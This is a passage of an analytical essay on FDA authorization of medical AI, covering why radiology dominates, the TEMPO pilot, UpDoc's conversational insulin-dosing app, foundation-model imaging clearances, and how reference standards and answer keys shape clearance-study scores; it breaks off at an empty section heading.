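Radiology had usable data early. Lee and Youn point to DICOM, a shared standard for medical images introduced in the 1980s and 1990s, which gave the specialty machine-readable archives decades before others had anything similar. They note that AI in pathology grew after departments digitized their slides, and that AI for polyp detection grew after researchers assembled annotated colonoscopy videos.

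This is a reasonable explanation, but Lee and Youn didn't measure how much data any specialty had. The numbers outside radiology are also small. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, pathology went from one authorization to six, and gastroenterology and urology from four to 19. Polyp detection gained its first predicate in 2021, so data and precedent could each explain its growth.

The timing in radiology also shows that stored images were not enough on their own. The archives existed long before 2016, but radiology had only 15 entries on the list by the end of 2015. The deep-learning methods that came later were needed too, and Lee and Youn include them in their account.

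Developers need labels as well as images, and expert labels take time. The test set for the Methinks stroke software alone took at least 672 readings, two for each scan. Neither Lee and Youn nor Alshahrani measured what labels cost. The closest evidence is Lee and Youn's observation that products became easier to develop because newer methods can learn from whole pathology slides without experts marking every region in detail.

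The supply of labels also depends on whether experts agree, so labelled data may be scarce partly because there is no agreed answer. Two radiologists can label thousands of scans for blocked arteries because they mostly agree on what the scans show. Labelling thousands of replies about chest pain would produce far more disputes, and extra money would not settle all of them.

A general shortage of data can't explain why chatbots are missing from the list. Developers have trained them on huge amounts of text, and people already ask them for medical advice.

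Scanner makers had their own reason to choose radiology: they already sold the machines and could add AI as a feature. Lee and Youn compared start-ups with scanner makers and other large, long-established companies, and found that a start-up's authorization had about five times the odds of being outside radiology (95% confidence interval 3.3–7.8). The interval widened to 2.0–12.7 when they accounted for several devices coming from the same firm. Technology companies were even less focused on radiology, with 3 of their 13 authorizations there, but there were only five such companies, too few to conclude much from.

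The difference between old and new companies explains only part of radiology's lead. Without the authorizations held by the large established companies, radiology still has 736 of the remaining 1,045, or 70.4%, compared with 76.5% when we include them. Removing the 399 imaging equipment entries from Alshahrani's count gives a similar result. Even if the radiology panel handled all 399, its share of the rest would be 68.4%. Most start-ups had no scanner business to protect, yet their authorizations were also mostly in radiology.

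Payment is the least tested explanation. A hospital may be more willing to buy software that an insurer will pay for, and a company may design its product accordingly. But neither Lee and Youn nor Alshahrani recorded payments for imaging AI. A proper test would compare the number of submissions for a type of software before and after insurers began to pay for it. Finding that approvals and payments rose together would not show that payment led to the approvals, because authorization can itself make an insurer more willing to pay.

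### A pilot that puts patients before authorization

A 2026 pilot outside radiology directly links payment to FDA rules. TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, lets selected companies supply devices to patients before the FDA has authorized those devices for the intended use. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits this exception to care provided under ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition. A company generally still needs authorization to offer the same device for that use elsewhere.

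The agency plans to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes; more advanced ones, such as diabetes; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not have the potential to cause serious harm. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, care providers must also get enhanced consent from patients.

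In return, the companies collect data on how their devices perform and are expected to apply for authorization later. The FDA suggests that they propose performance goals, a statistical plan for analysing patient outcomes and a date for their application.

The agency named Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July. By 21 August there were four, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*:

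| Company | What its product does |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | Tracks metabolic and nutritional status, gives tailored guidance and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Helps doctors and nurses adjust medication for adults with stage 2 high blood pressure |
| Limbic | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | Supports adults with moderate depression or anxiety through a phone app, alongside therapy or medication |

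Limbic's voice agent performs an open-ended task. It holds 20-minute therapy sessions by phone with clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. No panel of therapists could write an answer key for these sessions, but researchers can measure whether patients become less depressed, and the FDA asks for evidence about patient outcomes in the pilot. The agency can therefore let such a product reach patients without first defining a correct conversation.

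FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of participating devices for these uses, so selection does not show that a product works. Some products also exclude the patients for whom a bad answer could be most dangerous. MedTech Dive reported that SonderMind's app is not for people experiencing suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

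The pilot shows that some companies will bring open-ended products to the FDA when they can postpone the full application and get access to Medicare payments. Because it offers both, we can't tell which attracted them. The lack of imaging products among the participants isn't informative, since the FDA chose the four areas in advance.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The law has the clearest effect. It explains why much text-based advice for clinicians doesn't need to be on the list, but not why imaging software has grown or why medical advice for patients is nearly absent. Scanner makers and the ContaCT grant have some influence, but it is limited. If we leave out imaging equipment and the 85 clearances that followed ContaCT, radiology still accounts for about 66% of what remains.

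That remainder is harder to explain. Imaging has agreed answers, large archives and many predicates, so we can't tell from a count of imaging devices how much each of these contributed. Payment could have added to the effect of any of them.

The FDA has cleared many products that sharpen images, so a product does not need an answer key to be authorized. This rules out the strongest version of the agreed-answer explanation, but agreed answers may still improve a product's chances. De Novo requests are the best place to look for that effect because those applicants had no predicate to rely on. Researchers would need to compare the 40 grants with the declined requests, which the list leaves out.

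## What happened when language models reached the regulator

A count of devices can't separate these causes, but the documents for a single product can show how its maker turned a broad technology into something the FDA could review. Like a medical case report, one such example is enough to prove that something can happen, but even a dozen would not show how often it does.

The most informative case so far is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December. In a June 2026 announcement, the company behind the app called this the first clearance for medical software that uses "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026).

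### A dose calculator with a conversation around it

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the app works. A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rules for changing the dose, and what to do if glucose runs too high or too low. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or by talking to a conversational agent. The software applies the clinician's rules to these data and gives the patient the next dose to take.

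Once the clinician has set the plan, each set of readings has exactly one correct dose. For example, a plan might start a patient on 20 units and add 10% whenever three fasting readings average more than 130 mg/dL. If the readings are 128, 126 and 181, the average is 145, so the next dose is 22 units. Anyone with the plan and a calculator can check that. How aggressively to treat the patient is an open-ended judgment, which the clinician makes before the software calculates anything.

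UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older program that also calculates insulin doses, and both have the product code for drug dose calculators. The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies" in the decision summary. The company confirmed that it had done no clinical testing in its own summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025). The FDA relied on software verification, cybersecurity testing and usability studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. It concluded that people could operate the app without dangerous mistakes, but the public documents don't give the number of participants or the errors they made.

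Voice and chat are another way to enter data, as the comparison with d-Nav suggests, but they can go wrong in ways that a keypad can't. Suppose the patient in the example had said "one eighty-one, no, sorry, one eighteen". The average should then be 124 and the dose should stay at 20 units. If the agent recorded 181, the arithmetic would be correct but the dose would be wrong. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies this as the main risk in such a design, because a language model is unlikely to invent an insulin dose but could pass the wrong facts to the calculator. UpDoc may well have tested for such errors, but there is no public error rate. Limits on dose changes would reduce the harm. By default the dose can change by no more than 20% at a time, and increases come at least three days apart.

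Symptoms are harder to record than numbers. According to the company, UpDoc doesn't interpret them and only logs whether they are present. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This fixed response is a sensible way to avoid a difficult judgment, though it leads to some unnecessary visits. When a patient mentions feeling "a bit off since lunch", the agent still has to decide whether the remark is a symptom or small talk. If it misses a symptom, the app could raise a dose that it should have held. The public documents don't show how often the agent misses symptoms, how often the app locks, or how the agent replies when a patient asks about something else.

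The FDA also cleared a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new application. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose, and data imported from a new source must match manual entries exactly. The plan also allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to the app's screens and instructions. This could greatly affect how well patients understand the app and how accurately the software interprets their responses, even though the dose calculation stays the same.

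### Whether the FDA reviewed a language model at all

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearances, wasn't sure whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one. Two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, have since connected the announcement to the December clearance. But in September 2026, the government's spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI.

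These accounts are hard to reconcile. The version the FDA cleared may have used older speech software, the government may not count a model that only collects data, or the spokesperson may have been wrong. Innolitics cites 2024 news reports that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4, which makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

We can learn little from the public documents about how the FDA evaluates language models if those documents would look the same for a conversation run on a simple phone menu. UpDoc shows that a company can get a conversational product cleared when the calculation behind it is fixed, but it is weak evidence that the FDA has found a way to test the conversation.

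The choice of predicate mattered here too. ContaCT's successors must meet special controls that specify what their test sets should contain. Innolitics points out that the regulation for dose calculators, which the FDA originally wrote for lung-function calculators, has no such detailed list. By claiming equivalence to a calculator, UpDoc came under a rule that requires no particular test of a conversation.

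Innolitics advises other companies to do much the same. It recommends that they turn free conversation into structured fields backed by fixed clinical logic, unless they want to go through a De Novo request. Innolitics sells this kind of help, so it has an interest in making the route look attractive. But if companies follow the advice, the preference for exact answers will shape products long before the FDA sees them, and that influence would not appear in any record of refusals.

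### The trial that came before the product

In its announcement, UpDoc cites a "landmark clinical trial" that its founders led at Stanford. The trial, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to voice software or usual care for eight weeks. Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. Patients in the software group told a smart speaker their fasting glucose and insulin use each day, and the speaker told them how much insulin to take, based on a protocol their clinician had chosen.

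| | Voice software (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose target | 13 | 4 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed, by patients' own logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |

Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The software group had 11 milder episodes, and the usual-care group had 10.

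These are large differences for such a small trial, though there are reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and someone who stopped filling in the log looked the same as someone who stopped taking insulin. Glucose also got worse in the usual-care group, which may exaggerate the benefit. Nayak and colleagues didn't compare the speaker with an ordinary app that used the same dosing rules, so we can't tell how much the voice contributed. They think the main causes of the improvement were frequent dose changes and patients' adherence to the protocol.

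The trial's software ran on Amazon's Alexa and followed fixed rules, so it was not a large language model either. The trial therefore supports UpDoc's protocol, which was already easy to check, but gives little evidence about the conversation that the company now advertises. Still, Nayak and colleagues could test a conversational product without an answer key for the conversations, because they could measure blood glucose.

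UpDoc's next product may get a more demanding test. In September 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal research funder, awarded the company up to $9.2 million to develop an agent for heart failure. According to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE* (Pennic, 2026), the agent would adjust medication and diet, recommend rehabilitation and alert a clinician when a patient is getting dangerously worse. The 39-month plan includes independent comparisons with cardiologists, followed by clinical trials under an exemption that allows researchers to study an unauthorized device in patients. These steps are part of the funder's programme, so they don't prove that the FDA would have required them.

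Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each product, and chains of predicates would suit that strategy.

### General models, cleared one finding at a time

Imaging companies have also brought *foundation models* to the FDA. These are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many specific tasks. On 7 January 2026, the FDA cleared software from Aidoc that uses one to flag urgent CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The clearance covers 11 findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, liver injury and pelvic fracture.

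The product has the same FDA product code as ContaCT, and its predicate was an Aidoc program that flags a single condition, a tear in the wall of the aorta. Aidoc tested each of the 11 findings separately against a reference standard set by three senior radiologists. Each test used 280 scans, about half of which showed the condition. Many scans were used in more than one test, so the total was 1,769 different scans, from six American sites. Aidoc had set a goal of an area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every finding. In the FDA's published summary, the results ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to a rounded 1.00 for spleen injury.

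The test is essentially the ContaCT test repeated 11 times. A general model may have made the detectors cheaper to build, but someone still had to collect about 140 positive scans for each condition. The documents also follow a familiar template. The conclusion of Aidoc's summary describes both the new product and its predicate as software for finding blood clots in the lungs, although neither is. That wording was presumably left over from an earlier application.

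Testing findings separately doesn't show how often a scan will trigger at least one false alarm, which is what a busy radiologist would notice. This matters more as the list of findings grows. A hospital runs all 11 detectors on each scan, and each has a false-alarm rate between 0.7% and 4.3%. These rates imply that between 4% and 27% of scans with none of the 11 conditions would trigger at least one false alarm, depending on how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. If the mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 24%. The real figure could be lower, because some of the scans used to measure false alarms came from patients with other illnesses, who may be harder to classify. Aidoc also tested stricter cut-offs, but the summary doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the whole scan.

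The FDA has since cleared a second version for four more findings, including a collapsed lung and a dislocated shoulder. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* dates that clearance to 26 February. Aidoc markets the January product, together with three findings it already had clearance for, as "comprehensive". Fourteen findings is a lot for one product, but they don't include tumours, which a radiologist reading the same scan would also look for.

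DeepHealth took a similar approach with chest X-rays. In September 2026 the FDA cleared its software, also built on a foundation model, to detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) quotes an executive describing the product as a broadly trained model "translated into a precise, FDA-cleared clinical capability". That description fits both companies' strategy. The clearance covers only the specified task, not the model's other abilities.

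### Software that drafts the radiologist's report

A written radiology report is harder to score than a flag because two good radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words, mention different minor findings and express different degrees of doubt. Several companies have built software that drafts these reports for a radiologist to edit and approve, and three of these products have received the FDA's *breakthrough device designation*.

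The FDA's Breakthrough Device designation is for technology that could significantly improve the diagnosis of severe disease and meet an unmet need. It is supposed to speed up the path to market, but the company still has to apply for authorization before it can sell the device. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai says that 16% of designated devices have gained authorization. Many of the others are probably still in development, so the figure doesn't show how many failed, but it is a good reason not to count designations as approvals.

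Cognita's chest X-ray software was the first of the three, in March 2026. It uses a vision language model, which takes an image and produces text. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports preliminary internal data in which radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with the software and detection improved by 16% to 65%, depending on the finding.

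Aidoc's First Read followed in June. The company wants it to draft reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Its breakthrough designation covers only four of them, all life-threatening, according to a footnote in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This may not be another case of a general product entering through a short list of checkable findings, because the programme is for severe diseases and minor findings might not have qualified however easy they were to check.

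Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November. Its software drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's clinical history. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw the draft finished their reports in 49% less time (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test on 14 important types of finding, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

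Both results are encouraging, but neither includes a count of the abnormalities the software invented or the mistakes a hurried radiologist left in the final report. The time saved is also ambiguous. Radiologists might finish sooner because the draft spares them typing or because they look at the image less carefully, and the two have very different consequences for patients.

None of the three products had clearance as of the latest reports. Aidoc's and Cognita's were still under evaluation in August (Reuter, 2026, *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*), and Harrison.ai described its own as investigational in November.

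The FDA did clear the DeepHealth product in that headline, in a letter dated 28 July 2026. The product reads breast ultrasounds and generates a report, but a different kind of report from those of the other three. Innolitics' *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)*, which uses the product's original name, lists the outputs as the location of a suspicious lesion, a category on the standard scale for how worrying it is, and descriptions of its shape, orientation, margin and other features from a fixed vocabulary. A tester can compare each of these with a radiologist's choice from the same options. With a free-text draft, the tester would also have to decide whether a missing sentence matters.

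## How clearance studies decide what the correct answer is

When a study tests software against a radiologist's choice from a fixed list, that choice counts as the correct answer. Companies, with advice from the FDA, make most of the decisions about which specialists provide these answers, what they may look at and what happens when they disagree. The software's scores depend on these decisions.

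OsteoDetect, the wrist-fracture detector that later breast software used as a predicate, has one of the fuller public records. Its maker, Imagen Technologies, received a De Novo grant for it in May 2018. The software checks X-rays of adult wrists for a break near the end of the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side, and draws a box around any it finds. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes one study of the software alone and another of clinicians using it.

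### Three surgeons and a thousand X-rays

For the first study, Imagen drew 1,000 images at random from a database of consecutive patients who had wrist X-rays between November 2016 and April 2017. It had used none of these images to develop the software. Sampling from consecutive patients makes it harder for a company to fill the test with easy cases, and a third of these X-rays showed wrists after surgery. But the FDA redacted the name of the place that supplied the X-rays, so outsiders can't judge how typical its patients were.

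Three hand surgeons read each image independently. If at least two of them saw a fracture, the image counted as fractured. Each surgeon who saw one also drew the smallest box enclosing it, and Imagen combined these boxes into one region. The software's box counted as correct if it overlapped that region by at least one pixel. This generous rule probably made little difference, because the boxes that passed were centred on average 34 pixels from the centre of the surgeons' region, and a typical box was nearly 200 pixels across.

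The software's area under the ROC curve was 0.965, with a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 90.2%. These rates imply that the surgeons, by vote, labeled 316 of the images as fractured, and that the software flagged 291 of those and raised false alarms on 67 of the other 684.

The device's specificity was much lower on wrists that had been through surgery: 77.9%, compared with 93.4% for other wrists, on front-view X-rays, and 75.0%, compared with 95.1%, on side views. The summary nevertheless lists surgery among the factors that did not statistically affect performance, which seems inconsistent with confidence intervals that don't overlap. Part of the difference may come from the answer key, since one surgeon might call a healing bone fractured and another might not. The published results don't show how often the surgeons split two to one.

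The surgeons also worked from the X-rays alone. If a crack was too fine for them to see, the study labeled the image healthy and counted it as an error if the software flagged the crack.

### The same cases with and without the software

Clinicians make the diagnosis when they use OsteoDetect, so Imagen also had to show that the software helps them read X-rays better. It recruited 24 clinicians, four each from six groups: radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons, emergency physicians, emergency physician assistants, internists and family doctors. Each read the same 200 cases twice, once with the software and once without, at least a month apart so they would forget the images. For every case they answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call this a *multi-reader multi-case study*, or reader study for short.

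| | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found, out of 2,136 readings | 1,596 (74.7%) | 1,715 (80.3%) |
| Healthy wrists read correctly, out of 2,664 readings | 2,368 (88.9%) | 2,436 (91.4%) |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.840 | 0.889 |

With the software, the clinicians gave 187 more correct answers in 4,800 readings, a net gain of about 4%. When FDA announced its decision, it said both studies showed that readers improved, although the first study had no readers.

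Even with the software's help, the clinicians scored well below the software alone. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians judged whole cases of two or three images while the software judged single images. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the clinicians sometimes overruled the software's correct marks.

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the agency's guidance on testing detection software for radiology, describes several ways such a study can mislead. Companies may add diseased cases so that they need fewer readings. In the OsteoDetect reader study, 44.5% of the cases had fractures. Readers who notice this may report more fractures than they would at work. They also know that no patient depends on their answer. These problems affect the readings both with and without the software, so the difference between the two scores is more trustworthy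 than either score alone. The guidance also advises against using the people who write the answer key as readers, since they would be grading themselves.

Later fracture detectors followed a similar design. Gleamer, a French company, had 24 clinicians read 480 cases that a panel of three radiologists had labelled. According to FDA's 2023 clearance summary, its software BoneView raised their sensitivity from 64.8% to 75.2% and their specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%. The company then extended BoneView to children without a new reader study. It tested the software alone on 2,000 X-rays of patients aged 2 to 21 and found results close to those for adults. It relied on the earlier study, whose youngest patient was 21, as evidence of the software's effect on clinicians.

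Triage software usually needs only a test of the software alone, plus evidence that it speeds up the work. Annalise Enterprise, which flags five conditions on chest X-rays, is an example. The FDA's 2025 summary reports areas under the curve between 0.972 and 0.989 on 3,252 consecutive cases from sites in four American hospital networks. The company had already used these cases in three earlier applications. The agency's guidance for detection software, which doesn't cover triage products, discourages reusing test cases because developers who repeatedly see results from the same test can end up fitting their software to it.

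### Some reference standards are firmer than others

The FDA guidance lists several acceptable sources for the answer key: another device, an established procedure such as a biopsy, follow-up scans or examinations, and the opinion of clinicians. It doesn't rank them. A rough ranking is possible if we ask how far each one depends on somebody's opinion of the image that the software also sees:

| Reference standard, firmest first | Example | How it can still be wrong |
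|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | A lung nodule stays stable for two years | A slow cancer can look stable, and treatment can change the outcome |
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue from the nodule | The needle can miss the tumour, and pathologists disagree |
| Another test | A bone-density scan checks an estimate made from an X-ray | The second test has its own errors and its own cut-off |
| Expert panel | Three surgeons vote on an X-ray | Experts can make the same mistake |
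| Single reader | One radiologist labels each scan | Nobody catches a slip |

RevealAI-Lung, which the FDA cleared in January 2026, was tested against the two firmest standards. The software scores how closely a lung nodule on a CT scan resembles known cancers. According to Innolitics, its maker tested it only on nodules whose diagnosis had been confirmed by pathology or, for benign nodules, by two years of scans. Ten radiologists judged nodules from 108 patients, and their area under the curve was 0.538 without the software and 0.719 with it.

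A score of 0.538 is barely better than guessing. Radiologists would do better in ordinary work, because the company had matched the benign and malignant nodules by size, which removed one of the best clues. But if a panel of radiologists had decided the correct answers for these scans by vote, many of those answers would probably have been wrong. The study might not have revealed the errors, because the readers and the panel would have relied on the same misleading features.

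A study that requires a biopsy or two years of follow-up to confirm the correct answer leaves out the many patients who have neither. Its results may not apply to those patients, a problem called *verification bias*. Patients whose nodules look harmless are probably less likely to have a biopsy, so the people left out may differ from those who remain.

OsteoSight Hip looks for signs of low bone density on an ordinary hip X-ray. Its maker checked it against another test, a bone-density scan taken within 12 months. In the FDA's 2025 summary, "low" means a T-score below −1.0, or more than one standard deviation below the average for healthy young adults. The reference is a physical measurement, so no panel has to vote. But the cut-off is a convention, and two patients with scores of −0.9 and −1.1 get opposite labels even though their bone density is very similar.

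OsteoSight's maker calls the bone-density scan the accepted "gold standard", but companies also use that phrase for weaker standards. One example is VitruvianScan, which measures fat and muscle on MRI scans, though its 2024 FDA summary doesn't describe it as AI. Its maker compared operators' results with a "gold standard" that was the average of three radiologists' results.

### Many summaries don't give the standard

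For many products, the public can't tell which kind of standard the company used. Youssef and colleagues looked for this information in the summaries of the 98 radiology programs whose predicates they had traced:

| How the company determined the correct answer | Programs |
|---|---|
| No information | 56 |
| Experts, with no details of their qualifications | 27 |
| Biopsy | 7 |
| Experts applying an established clinical scale | 5 |
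| Measurement by a specific device | 3 |

Allegretto's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* reports a similar result from a study by Khunte and colleagues. Khunte's team found that 51.6% of the summaries for 151 imaging algorithms cleared by the FDA between 2008 and 2021 specified the reference standard. That is somewhat higher than the 43% calculated from the table, but the two teams covered different years and products.

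A company may have had a standard, and FDA reviewers may have seen it, even if the public summary doesn't describe it. These summaries are short and can be patchy even for one product. Gleamer's summary describes the panel behind the reader study but leaves out who labelled the nearly 11,000 X-rays used to test BoneView on its own. The recent summaries for Annalise, OsteoSight and RevealAI-Lung all describe their standards, but three examples are too few to show that companies in general have become more open.

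### When the answer key is wrong

This example shows how mistakes in the answer key affect a score. Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 cases, of which 200 really have the disease. The panel labels 180 of these as positive and misses 20. It wrongly labels 40 of the 800 healthy cases as positive. The key therefore has 220 positive cases and 780 negative ones.

Suppose the software is right every time. It flags all 200 diseased cases, but only 180 of them are among the 220 positives in the key. The other 40 positives are healthy, so the software correctly doesn't flag them, but each counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 180/220, or 81.8%. The software also flags the 20 diseased cases that the panel missed, and each counts as a false alarm. These 20 are among the 780 cases labeled healthy in the key, so its measured specificity is 760/780, or 97.4%.

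Software that copied every one of the panel's mistakes would get a perfect score. Software that was exactly as accurate as the panel, but made unrelated mistakes, would do worst of all:

| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Copies the panel | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| As accurate as the panel, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 95% | 74.5% | 92.8% |

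With this answer key, any program that scored above 81.8% for sensitivity would have to repeat some of the panel's false alarms. A buyer who saw only the scores would choose a program that copied the panel's answers over one that was always right.

Software could realistically copy specialists' mistakes, because companies often train it on labels from the same kind of specialist who later writes the answer key. If those specialists tend to overlook faint fractures, the software learns to treat faint fractures as healthy bone, and its answers are scored as correct.

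Adding more specialists reduces the errors in the key, but the result depends on how the company combines their opinions. Suppose three readers label the same 1,000 cases, and each detects 90% of the disease and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy cases. If their mistakes are independent, three simple rules give very different keys:

| Rule for calling a case positive | Diseased cases (of 200) | Healthy cases (of 800) | Total positives |
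|---|---|---|---|
| All three readers say so | 146 | 0 | 146 |
| At least two say so | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| At least one says so | 200 | 114 | 314 |

The readers and the scans are the same in every row, yet the number of "diseased" cases more than doubles.

Companies use different rules. For OsteoDetect, Imagen required two of its three surgeons to agree. The makers of Annalise and the Methinks stroke software used two readers and brought in a third when the two disagreed, which gives the same labels as a majority vote as long as the third reader decides independently. The maker of qXR-Detect, which marks suspicious regions on chest X-rays, had three people outline the regions in each scan. According to Innolitics's account of the January 2026 clearance, a scan was positive for a category if it had "at least one ground truth boundary", which seems to mean that one person's outline was enough.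 Counting a single outline may be sensible for software meant to point out anything suspicious, but qXR-Detect's sensitivity would then not measure quite the same thing as OsteoDetect's.

In its guide to labelling panels, Innolitics complains of "inconsistent practices", including different panel sizes, voting rules and ways of averaging measurements. The clearances do use different voting rules.

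A majority vote probably corrects fewer mistakes than the table suggests, because the surgeons' mistakes aren't independent. Three surgeons looking at the same blurry X-ray are likely to miss the same fracture. The agency's guidance recommends confidence intervals that allow for variation in the answer key where appropriate. Imagen's interval for sensitivity, 88.6% to 94.6%, came from a formula that accounts for the number of images but treats the surgeons' votes as exact.

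### How often specialists disagree

Biopsy is near the top of the ranking, but a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from a set of 240. The pathologists' diagnoses matched the consensus of three experts 75.3% of the time.

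Agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis. It was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without unusual cells, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that remain inside the milk ducts), and 48% for atypia (cells that look unusual but aren't cancerous). Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases, and the pathologists saw one slide per case and couldn't ask for a second opinion, so everyday agreement should be higher than 75%. The low figure for atypia is harder to attribute to the study's design, because it doesn't depend on how many atypia cases were in the set.

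A company that tested software only on invasive cancers and clearly benign tissue would have a very reliable answer key. Adding cases of atypia would make the key much less reliable, even with the same experts and voting rule.

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that a pathologist's label describes how cells look under a microscope, but some tumours that look like cancer would never have harmed the patient. Software trained on these labels could reproduce them perfectly and still fail to distinguish dangerous tumours from harmless ones. A larger panel wouldn't help, even if every pathologist agreed, because none of them can tell how the tumour would have developed.

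The firmest standard for judging a diagnosis is what later happens to the patient, but this is often unavailable for the cases where we most need it. Doctors usually treat a tumour once a pathologist has called it cancer, so nobody learns what it would have done if left alone. Adamson and Welch suggest a separate label for cases on which pathologists disagree, so that software could learn to recognise them instead of forcing each one into "cancer" or "not cancer". This would make the uncertainty visible, though it wouldn't show which tumours are harmless.

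Hospitals can run into similar problems when they test products. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz and colleagues (2021) followed a large American hospital as it evaluated five AI tools for radiology. The tools' reported accuracy was high, but they disappointed staff in trials. The study traces this largely to the labels, which recorded experts' conclusions but left out much of how they reach a diagnosis. A radiologist at work may also check the patient's history, compare older scans or phone the referring doctor. The study covered only one hospital, so it can't show how common the problem is. OsteoDetect's answer key also leaves out this wider diagnostic work, because the surgeons judged only X-rays.

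### Is a convention good enough?

A defender of these studies could accept all of this and still argue that an answer key can be useful without being the final truth. Doctors treat a broken wrist largely based on what a specialist sees on the X-ray. If software can predict what three hand surgeons would conclude, a family doctor at a clinic without a hand surgeon can get something like their opinion. A shared convention also makes results comparable. Two companies that both define low bone density as a T-score below −1.0 are at least trying to detect the same thing, even if −1.1 would be as reasonable a cut-off.

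This argument works well for wrist fractures and bone density, but it is weaker for cancer, because even a perfectly consistent convention can count harmless tumours as disease.

The argument also requires that other people can apply the convention, and most companies don't publish enough for that. Youssef and colleagues found no labelling instructions for any of the 98 programs, even after searching product websites and journal articles. Imagen's summary does include the instruction for drawing boxes and the voting rule, but a rival would still have to guess how the surgeons treated a half-healed fracture. So for many products, the "agreed" answer is what a few specialists agreed on in a single study.

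Of the 42 programs in Youssef's count with any description of the standard, 10 used a biopsy or a device measurement, and the other 32, about three quarters, relied on experts' judgment. That share probably exaggerates how much the answer depends on the procedure rather than the disease, because on many scans the experts would agree without a vote. A bone in two pieces looks broken to almost everyone, and nearly all of Elmore's pathologists recognised invasive cancer. The voting rule matters mainly for borderline cases, and the company partly controls how many of those are in the test.

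A vote can produce a single label for almost any yes-or-no question, including whether someone who messages about chest pain should go to the emergency room tonight. Three doctors could vote on a thousand such messages, and the table of results would look as tidy as OsteoDetect's. Regulators therefore can't tell from an answer key alone whether experts agreed on the answers. They would need to know how often the experts disagreed before the vote.

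## Whether accuracy on the approved task predicts benefit to patients

Even if the software scores well against a sound answer key, patients benefit only if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it, those decisions change the treatment, and the new treatment helps. If a family doctor overlooks a broken wrist, then notices the box the software drew around it and applies a cast, the patient probably benefits. But the software might also flag fractures the doctor had already seen or, in cancer screening, tumours that would never have caused trouble.

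### What the public record contains

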